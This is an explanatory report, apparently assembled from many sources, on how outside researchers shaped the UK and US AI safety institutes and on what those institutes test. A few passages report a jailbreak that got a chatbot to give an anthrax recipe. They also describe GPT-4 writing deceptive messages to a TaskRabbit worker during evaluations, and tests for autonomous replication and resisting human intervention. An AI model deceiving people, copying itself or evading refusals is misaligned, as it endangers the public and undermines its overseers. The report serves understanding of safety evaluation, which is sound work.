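# Outside researchers and the founding of the UK and US AI safety institutes

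## What the institutes are and how outside influence can be judged

In November 2023 the British and American governments each set up a public body to test advanced AI models for dangers, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computer networks. Both bodies still exist, under other names. The British one (the UK institute) began as the AI Safety Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, and the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The American one (the US institute) began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently in autumn 2026.

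It is harder to say who brought about the two institutes. Company heads, ministers, civil servants and security agencies all influenced the decisions of 2023, as did researchers and advocates at universities and nonprofits. How much those researchers and advocates mattered depends on the decision in question and on what one accepts as proof.

### What the two bodies do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Both institutes mainly do model evaluation, which means finding out what a model can do, and especially whether it can help someone cause serious harm.

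The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four specialists at the UK institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and equipment with a recipe. The institute passes results like this to the developer, which tries to fix the fault. It also tests models' abilities, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. It also briefs policymakers, funds outside research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

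The US institute has similar core duties and some extra ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the institute's duties unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparisons of American models with those of adversaries, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a safety tester that was added after the founding.

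Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can order a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. The US institute works through voluntary agreements, and the UK institute, according to The New York Times, does not even receive information about how developers train their top models. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Because the institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models, the developers' attitude mattered from the start. And because the institutes have little to offer except expertise, much depends on whom they hire.

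### Staff and money in 2026

The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the UK institute in May 2026. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff alone, so the total is probably somewhat higher. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times that of its US counterpart, which would mean the US institute has around 30 people.

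Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets are mostly consistent once a loan to the American institute is taken into account. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American institute for fiscal 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. IFP, a think tank that wants the budget raised, puts it at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The British AI Security Institute gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the May 2026 exchange rate, which is nearly six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million.

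The US figure may rise. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year. But IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending.

### Main events, March 2023 to April 2024

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
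| 13 March 2023 | UK | Government announces a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) |
| 22 March 2023 | US | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 April 2023 | UK | Government commits an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May 2023 | UK | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
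| 30 May 2023 | US | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 18 June 2023 | UK | Government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Taskforce |
| 21 July 2023 | US | Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 7 September 2023 | UK | The Taskforce, now the Frontier AI Taskforce, announces its advisory board |
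| 26 October 2023 | UK | Sunak announces the plan for an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1 November 2023 | US | Government announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Sunak launches the UK institute on the second day |
| 7 February 2024 | US | Commerce Department names Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, to lead the US institute |
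| March 2024 | US | Congress provides up to $10 million for the US institute |
| 1 April 2024 | Both | The two governments agree to test models together |
| 16 April 2024 | US | Commerce Department names Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, head of AI safety at the US institute |

### Who counts as an outsider

An outside researcher is a researcher or advocate who worked for neither a developer nor the government at the time of the act being judged. For example, a professor who publishes a proposal for government testing counts as an outside researcher. If the same professor joins the civil service a month later, anything they do in that job counts as the act of an official.

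The AI safety community includes the researchers, nonprofits and funders whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of these people work for developers and some work in government, so members of the community are not necessarily outsiders. Effective altruism is a wider movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It gives a great deal to global health, but many of its members and funders put AI risk first. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, was the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits in 2023 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

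These terms are easy to confuse. A claim that effective altruists shaped one of the institutes could be true because of an adviser at a nonprofit, an employee of Anthropic or a civil servant, but only the adviser would be an outside researcher.

Outsiders and developers are also hard to separate, because the same people move between the two groups. Jade Leung, vice-chair of the UK institute, led the governance team at OpenAI and has also been the prime minister's AI adviser. Kelly left the US institute after Donald Trump's inauguration and then joined Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, was the US institute's new head in April 2026 but lost the job within days. This report classifies each person by the post they held at the time, because without a fixed rule one could count any of them as company, government or independent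 to suit an argument.

The rule considers only employment, so it can miss other ties. Hogarth never worked for a developer, but he was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake only after he had joined the government's effort. Secondments are also hard to classify, because a researcher on loan from a nonprofit to a ministry works inside government but is still employed by the nonprofit. Each label therefore needs a note of any former employers, financial ties and secondments.

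### Four questions for every case

1. Did the outside act come before the decision?
2. Did the person have access to those deciding?
3. Does the decision contain something distinctive that outsiders had proposed?
4. Was anyone else pressing for the same thing?

Timing can rule out a claim of influence but does little to confirm one, which makes it what political scientists call a hoop test. It is hard to apply because the public usually sees only the date a decision was announced. Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, so he and his officials must have settled on it some time before. A proposal published the previous week would look like a cause but might well have come too late to affect the decision.

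Access means having a way to get the proposal to someone with power, such as a meeting, a seat on a board or a friend in the minister's office. A researcher without access may have anticipated the decision without influencing it. But a record of meetings is weak evidence of influence by itself, since ministers meet many people and act on the advice of few.

Distinctive content is the most informative of the four, where it exists. An unusual legal form, a particular list of dangers to test for or a peculiar phrase can be traced to a source, much as a copied mistake can reveal plagiarism. A general statement such as "Governments should take AI risk seriously" could have come from anyone. Even when the content is distinctive, the outside researchers may have got the idea from an AI developer or written it up with one.

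Pressure from other groups matters when judging what would have happened without the outside researchers. If company heads and security officials wanted the same body, it might have been created anyway. The researchers would then have contributed to the decision without being necessary to it, although people tend to hear "necessary" when someone says that a group was behind a decision.

The answers can also differ within a single case, because outsiders can influence whether a government acts, what it builds, and who runs the result. A prime minister could decide to act after talking to company heads, leave the design to civil servants, and then hire half the staff from nonprofits. The nonprofits would have had almost no influence on whether the body exists but a lot on its daily work. A campaign could also win a new agency and then have no say in its staffing. Showing that a nonprofit supplied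 the first researchers therefore does not prove that it got the body founded. The staff of a young agency choose much of what it tests, so influence over hiring can turn into influence over design.

### How far to trust the evidence

Documents of the time, such as published proposals, minutes, emails and official announcements, deserve the most weight because they record dates and wording more reliably than memory does. Later reference works are no substitute, since they can get such details wrong. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the UK institute's change of name to January 2025, but the government announced it on 14 February. Documents of the time mislead mainly by omission. Officials write announcements to present a decision, and seldom record who persuaded the minister to make it. The surviving record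 is also uneven, because nonprofits publish their proposals, while company heads make their case in private and intelligence agencies leave hardly any public trace. Anyone who works from public documents alone will therefore tend to give outsiders too much credit.

Testimony comes next. It includes what participants told a parliamentary or congressional committee, or otherwise said on the record, close to the time of the events. Committee witnesses face follow-up questions and can be penalized for lying. But they also prepare their answers, defend their institutions and address only what the members think to ask.

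Recollections from years later are weaker evidence, because people tend to remember the events that involved famous names. In 2026 the New York Times traced the UK institute to Sunak's 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and quoted his memory of it. That meeting took place on 24 May, a month after the Taskforce from which the institute grew had received its £100 million. The meeting may well explain why Sunak came to care about safety, but it can't be where the organisation began.

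Organisations' claims about their own impact rank lower still. Nonprofits depend on grants, which gives them reason to overstate their influence, though a group that fears being accused of capturing a government has reason to understate it. These claims are still worth reading, because staff may be the only people who know which memo went to which official, and such details can be checked. But claims from organisations with the same funder do not independently confirm each other. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, so an article there and a report by one of Coefficient Giving's grantees would not count as two independent sources.

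Anonymous reporting ranks last because readers cannot weigh the speaker's motives, though a precise anonymous account that fits a dated document can be better evidence than a vague memoir. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a story from The Information about three senior officials of the US institute moving to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said the commerce secretary had himself invited two White House officials to help manage the institute six months earlier. Each account favours the speaker's own side. ABC News later carried a similar account from two former officials, also unnamed, which makes the shift towards the White House more likely to be real but does not clarify the reason for it.

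## The proposal that governments should test AI models, 2021 to mid-2023

Governments tested some kinds of AI well before anyone proposed a safety institute. In 2019 NIST evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Between 2021 and mid-2023 a fairly small circle of researchers extended the idea of government testing to general-purpose models, and then to catastrophic harm. Some worked at nonprofits and universities, others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they often wrote together.

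### Measuring AI from inside government

Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the earliest of these proposals, used the NIST evaluation as one of its main examples. Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, and her co-author, Jack Clark, worked for Anthropic, an AI developer.

Whittlestone and Clark complained that AI kept surprising governments. Facial recognition and faked videos had spread before officials had any way to assess them, and calling in experts afterwards was too slow. The two wanted governments to track AI continuously, as they track inflation. Officials would test systems already on the market for bias and reliability, follow research through publication counts and benchmark scores, and judge how mature AI was in fields that mattered to policy, including security.

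Whittlestone and Clark proposed that government do much of this work itself. An in-house team would answer the questions policymakers had and give the state some people who understood the technology. Without one, they predicted, companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. They were vague about how to set this up, suggesting extra money for existing teams, a new department, or a network of agencies and academics coordinated by a central team.

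Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was a recognisable but distant forerunner of the institutes. Its suggested pilot projects included checking who is missing from AI datasets and holding competitions for industrial robots. None would have tested whether a chatbot could help make a weapon. Whittlestone and Clark allowed for confidential exchanges with companies about security threats, but otherwise they wanted governments to see only what an ordinary customer could see. The UK institute became best known for testing unreleased models, which requires the privileged access they said they were not asking for.

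The idea may have reached government through Matt Clifford, who is thanked in the acknowledgements. Two years later he was the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the technology trade body techUK. Clifford therefore knew of the idea early, though the acknowledgement doesn't show whether it persuaded him. The acknowledgements also thank Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

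### Testing for dangerous abilities

By early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano headed after leaving OpenAI, was already testing models before their wide release. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-4 test in March 2023 in the system card, a safety document published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the report itself, OpenAI committed to independent auditing of its technology.

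ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and defines it as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges. The team gave models tools and set them tasks that drew on these skills. In one trial, it had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs.

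The models fell well short of the threshold. In August 2023, *ARC Evals new report* concluded that casual users who could not train the models further were highly unlikely to get these versions anywhere near it. But the report also found that results depended heavily on the prompts and on the software around the model. Further training by the developers, even for unrelated purposes, could make a model considerably better at such tasks. A reassuring result therefore applied only to one version in one setup, and someone would have to repeat the test for each new version.

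The exercise showed that outsiders could test an unreleased model and learn something from it. But they depended heavily on the developer, since ARC Evals had no right to see anything that OpenAI or Anthropic chose to withhold. Beth Barnes, who founded the group, later wrote that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. ARC Evals submitted comments to an American government consultation on AI accountability, and later became a separate nonprofit called METR. The GPT-4 test gave anyone who wanted a public body a working example of what it might do, though the test was not itself a proposal for one.

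*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) turned this sort of testing into a general programme. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and called for tests of both what a model is able to do and what it is inclined to do. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition, building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", for which it cited ARC Evals' work. It recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, either through a malicious user or because the model itself pursued the wrong goals, and that they delay training or release if test results were worrying.

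Of the 21 authors, 13 worked for developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight included Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as well as Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, had helped organise a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations that February, and the authors thanked the participants for their ideas.

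Shevlane and colleagues cited Whittlestone and Clark when they advised policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, so the link between the two proposals is documented. They also recommended public investment in outside evaluation, compulsory external audits, and rules that would use the results. They did not recommend a state laboratory, and private auditors could have done nearly everything the paper proposed, provided that governments required developers to give them access.

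### A laboratory or a licence

The clearest call for a state laboratory came from Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. On 13 June 2023, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to "test, understand and control" advanced AI. Both men were outside advocates by then, though few outsiders have as much access to ministers.

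Sentinel was to have three jobs. It would develop ways to examine and contain advanced systems while working out how to regulate them. It would keep the British state close to the cutting edge, so that ministers had advice they could trust. It would also fund research into kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and control, which companies might neglect for commercial reasons. Developers could pledge to hand over the code and other details of their models, and the law might later require them to. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to form the core of an international regulator within five years.

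They warned that Sentinel would fail without enough money to work at the frontier, and for comparison they gave Google DeepMind's former budget of roughly £1 billion a year. It would also need freedom from ordinary civil service rules, tight information security and a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier AI company. They thought the government should not pay for it at all unless it would do so on a globally relevant scale. Part of the money was to come from winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which they thought had fallen behind.

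Blair and Hague made separate recommendations for the Taskforce because it already existed. They wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister and to have the power to hire a new team, along with the legal freedoms that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic. They also considered its £100 million too little. Their report came out seven weeks after the government announced the money, so it cannot be why the Taskforce was created. But it appeared five days before the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, when much about the unit was still undecided.

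Blair and Hague's proposal had no AI developers among its authors, but it still gave developers a role. Blair and Hague thought that most expertise in advanced AI was in the companies, and that British universities and advisory bodies had missed the rise of language models. They recommended abolishing the AI Council, the government's existing advisory group, and giving priority to the views of leading technology firms. They also proposed that industry specialists spend a year at a time in government, under a code of conduct to limit the companies' influence over regulation.

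In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread fast. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, was on several websites within a week of its limited release to researchers. They concluded that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, a right to information about what developers were building, and some way to make developers comply. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or perhaps even to develop one.

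Testing mattered in this scheme mainly because regulators would need the results. Anderljung and colleagues wanted thorough risk assessments and scrutiny by external experts, and suggested that governments help build a field of auditors. They said in a footnote that they took no view on which agency, new or existing, would be best to enforce the rules.

The paper had 24 authors. Seven worked for developers, if one counts Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller model company. Two more had other ties to OpenAI and 15 had none. Outsiders were the majority, but two of the three people credited with the writing, research and convening, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Seven of the 24, including Anderljung, Leung and Whittlestone, had also signed the May paper on extreme risks.

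GovAI had its own contacts with government. *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an Oxford nonprofit that began inside the university in 2018 and became independent in 2021. GovAI researchers sent the response to the White House science office on 7 July, the day after the frontier paper came out. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, Anderljung had also spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to AI regulation. He was outside government again when he wrote the frontier paper, but he knew the officials' problem from working with them.

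### How "frontier AI" became an official term

The paper's most visible legacy is its vocabulary. In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda for its summit, and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post checking the origin of the term, found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant little more than "cutting-edge".

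The term became associated with danger later. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues loosely defined frontier models as those close to or beyond the best existing ones and different from them in scale or design. In July Anderljung and colleagues added that such models could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten the public. Two OpenAI staff helped write that definition and OpenAI published the paper on its website, so Stilgoe was partly right. Some of the authors later wrote in Lawfare that they had "introduced the term", though they had in fact given a new meaning to an existing phrase.

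The word "frontier" spread within weeks. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 7 September the UK government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that the word appealed partly because it tended to be well received in Washington, where it had associations with discovery. The post also warns that people who used the industry's word might look sympathetic to the industry.

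It is unclear how closely the British government followed the July paper. Making Science Public attributes to the September announcement a definition that repeats 20 consecutive words from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager on GovAI's website. If the government wrote the definition, the match would be nearly conclusive evidence that it followed the paper closely. But the same sentence appears in O'Callaghan (2023), *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, as the journalist's own explanation rather than a quotation, so she may have copied it from the summary.

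The official wording is better evidence. In a written statement to the UK Parliament that September, the government said the unit's new name reflected its work on systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Two months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written "severe risks to public safety and global security". Such a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially in a text explaining the term they had defined.

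The UK government soon moved away from that definition. In October, *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit, defined the term by ability alone, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers models that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Within about three months, the official meaning had shifted from a definition that outsiders and OpenAI wrote together to one much like the companies' own. California has since defined a "frontier model" in its AI safety law (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

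### The proposals and the institute compared

The UK government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) on 2 November 2023, according to the technology secretary's update to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The document gives the new institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and the public exchange information. Most of the details have some precedent in the earlier texts.

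| Feature of the institute | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff run evaluations | Whittlestone and Clark; Blair and Hague | Whittlestone and Clark wanted mostly customer-level access |
| Tests for deception, autonomous replication and resistance to human intervention | ARC Evals; Shevlane and colleagues | Very little |
| Tests for help with cybercrime, weapons and disinformation | Shevlane and colleagues; Anderljung and colleagues | Very little |
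| Tests for bias and other harms to society | Whittlestone and Clark | The 2023 papers put extreme or severe risks first |
| Basic safety research | Blair and Hague | A far smaller budget |
| Voluntary access to companies' models | Blair and Hague | They thought the law might later require it |
| Exchange of information about risks | Shevlane and colleagues; Anderljung and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues also considered compulsory reporting |
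| No control over releases | None | Anderljung and colleagues considered licences |

The tests for loss of control are the best evidence that the government's plans for testing drew on the work of outside researchers. The government wanted to know whether models could "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene". ARC Evals had built its work around "autonomous replication and adaptation", and few people outside AI safety would have put those two abilities together. The idea began with outside researchers, but it is unclear who brought it to the government. Christiano had access as a member of the Taskforce's advisory board and a reviewer of the October discussion paper, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with ARC Evals, so either of them could have passed it on.

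Other borrowings came from the joint papers. The government planned to test for "weapons acquisition", the exact label in Shevlane and colleagues' list, and for the ability to create more powerful AI systems, which is also on that list. More of that paper's authors came from developers than from elsewhere, so these matches are better evidence of the whole circle's influence than of its independent members' influence.

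Many resemblances are too general to prove influence. Whittlestone and Clark wanted an "early warning system" so that AI would not catch governments off guard. The government used both expressions in 2023, but anyone writing about a fast-moving technology might do the same. The resemblance on tests of bias doesn't prove influence either, because the government named other work it would build on, including work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Even the central argument, that a state cannot govern what it doesn't understand, is common to every field of regulation.

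Blair and Hague came closest to proposing the institute as a whole, but the government's plan does not include their most distinctive demands. It has no budget on DeepMind's scale and no regulator built around the laboratory, and the new body was to build on the Turing Institute's work rather than replace it. The plan and their report share only the idea of a public organisation that tests advanced models and does safety research. By June, the Taskforce or the researchers around it could have reached that idea without reading the report.

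Some of the institute's features did not come from these texts and may have come from the government itself. The government put national security at the centre, arguing that some tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. Whittlestone and Clark had mentioned classified data only in passing. The institute would also cover specialised AI systems with a high potential for harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out of their definition. It got priority access to public supercomputers and, subject to review, funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade. It would house the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio was to lead.

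The government departed most from these proposals on regulatory power. Shevlane and colleagues wanted compulsory audits, Anderljung and colleagues wanted enforceable standards, and Blair and Hague wanted a regulator alongside Sentinel. Ministers adopted much of the testing programme, but they did not make the institute a regulator or have it judge whether a model was safe to release.

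## The creation of the Foundation Model Taskforce, March to April 2023

Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023 to help Britain build and use its own AI models. They gave it no work on safety at the time, but it later took up much of this testing programme.

### The two announcements

The Taskforce first appeared in the Integrated Review Refresh, the UK government's update of its defence and foreign policy, published on 13 March 2023. It took up one paragraph in a chapter on "strategic advantage", meaning the country's ability to achieve its aims against competitors. The government pointed to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and promised a group of experts from government and industry to advance "UK sovereign capability in foundation models", broadly the ability to build or run them without depending on the goodwill of foreign companies. The Taskforce would report to the prime minister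 and the technology secretary, and would start by proposing its own mission and options for investment. The government did not set a budget for it. The same review added £5 billion to the defence budget over two years, according to *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI.

The UK government announced the money six weeks later, on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. In it, Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and buy AI for public services. They hoped this would speed up diagnosis in hospitals and reduce teachers' routine work. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million that the March Budget had set aside for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power.

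| | 13 March 2023 | 24 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| National capability | Advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models | The same, with money for infrastructure |
| Public services | No specific plans | Procurement, with first pilots expected within six months |
| Safety | None | Work with industry on safe and reliable models |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | None | None |
| Budget | None given | Initial £100 million |

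Safety became part of the remit in April, mainly as a way to get people to use AI. Ministers reasoned that businesses and the public would adopt only systems they trusted, so the Taskforce should help the industry make its models safe and reliable. They also wanted Britain to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan went further, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and promising that the Taskforce would prioritise them. Her words could be an early sign of the later mission, but she and Sunak did not mention weapons, loss of control or access to unreleased models, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement.

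The government's later division of the Taskforce's work gives a rough idea of how much of it concerned safety. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute that November. DSIT kept what Markson called the other core parts of the mission, which were finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability.

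*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also describes the original Taskforce as a measure to support growth, and says that the government shifted it towards safety in June. It was written for GovAI, the nonprofit behind much of the work on frontier regulation, which would have benefited more if the paper had found a safety motive at the start.

### The case for national capability

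Sunak had economic reasons to want such a body. Productivity was growing slowly, business investment had stagnated and inflation was high. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government looked to technology for growth. In a white paper the same month, ministers said it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, for fear of stifling innovation.

Some outsiders were already pressing for national AI capability. The AI Council, an advisory group that Blair and Hague soon wanted to abolish, sent ministers a memo in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing the council wrote the following April, describes the memo as urging rapid action to build national capability in large language models. Adrian Joseph, a council member and chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT, made the same case to MPs.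 In its article on the new Taskforce, Tech Monitor reported that he had warned them of an "AI arms race" a month earlier and had called for national investment in language models.

The April briefing also contains a request that looks more like the later institute. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, and four other council members listed seven things that national capability should provide. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorous testing, before deployment, of what foundation models could and could not do. They were mostly interested in whether the models worked, but they also wanted places to test models for national security purposes. They welcomed the Taskforce but did not mention its £100 million, so they probably wrote before 24 April.

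So the government heard a call for testing before release that spring from people outside the AI safety community, but the first remit did not include it. The April press release quoted two outsiders, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute and Marc Warner, who headed the AI company Faculty and had contributed to the briefing. It quoted nobody from an AI safety organisation, and this choice of quotes suggests whose support ministers wanted.

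### The vaccine model

Ministers modelled the new unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, ran that team and reported directly to the prime minister. The team bought doses of several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, accepting that some of the money would be wasted. Britain began vaccinating people that December, and the Vaccine Taskforce became Whitehall's favourite example of getting something done quickly.

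Copying the Vaccine Taskforce for AI meant a chair from outside the civil service, direct access to the prime minister, a mix of officials and industry experts, and upfront funding. In June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised "the same agility and delegated authority". In practice that authority was limited. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) that the unit was functionally part of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the unit's spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. These limits help explain why Blair and Hague asked in June for the Vaccine Taskforce's legal freedoms.

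That October, *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023) pointed out a deeper problem with the comparison. The Vaccine Taskforce had a clear purpose, but governments did not agree on whether AI was a serious risk, let alone what to do about it. Ministers had asked the AI Taskforce to propose its own mission, and they funded it before they had found a chair. Whoever took the job would therefore have unusual freedom to change what the unit did.

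The choice of the vaccine unit as a model is poor evidence of outside influence, because the model came from the government's own recent experience and suits almost any purpose. In July 2026 the Burnham government announced another AI Taskforce and again cited the vaccine unit, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*. The new taskforce's job is to transform public services and promote growth, which is close to what Sunak's ministers wanted in April 2023.

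### Clifford, Rajkumar and Phillips

Matt Clifford's role in designing the Taskforce is the best documented. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. On 24 April ministers named him as their adviser on developing the Taskforce until they appointed a chair. TIME credited him in a profile with helping to design it in spring 2023. Clifford's explanation was that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until that year, none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The magazine described him as on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms, so he could have been passing on their concerns as easily as those of safety researchers.

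Nitarshan Rajkumar was closer to the research. He had been a software engineer in San Francisco and then a researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, before starting a doctorate at Cambridge. His student page at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab there lists work on measuring what language models can do and an interest in policy for "the responsible development of AGI", or AI with abilities as general as a human's. One of his two supervisors was David Krueger, an alignment researcher who later helped the Taskforce plan its research.

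It is less clear when Rajkumar joined the government. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join DSIT "in April", after Donelan recruited him, which would mean he arrived after the first announcement. But when Rajkumar left in August 2024, he said he had spent two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* adds that he had also worked for DSIT's predecessor. DSIT was created in February 2023, so if UKTN is right, he must have started before then. Rajkumar also says he created the AI Research Resource, which the government funded in the March Budget. He probably advised the older department from 2022 and then took up a new post in April 2023.

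The evidence about Rajkumar mostly concerns what came after the Taskforce's creation. In his leaving message he claimed to have helped create the institute, the summit and the AI Research Resource, "and more", but didn't name the Taskforce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a biography from his later fellowship, says he co-founded the institute while he was senior policy adviser to the technology secretary. Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" the government's investments in frontier AI safety, and Clifford gave him as much credit as anyone for Britain's progress in government AI expertise. These strong endorsements from people who worked with him make it likely that he helped to shape the Taskforce during 2023, but they don't show that he proposed it.

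There is even less evidence for James Phillips. He is a neuroscientist who joined No 10 after a January 2020 advert for "weirdos and misfits" by Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser. According to *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation (Dunn, 2026), Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could carry somebody else's politics, and one MP asked him what AI was. By June 2023 he had left government and co-written Blair and Hague's report.

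In his October article, Phillips said that concern over the speed of AI progress lay behind the decision to set up the Taskforce, and that his team in No 10 had grown worried after talking to AI researchers. Some of those researchers worked for tech companies and told the team that superintelligence was much closer than the public knew. Phillips did not claim to have designed the Taskforce. He may have helped to make No 10 receptive to such warnings, but at least some of them came from company employees.

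### The competing origin stories

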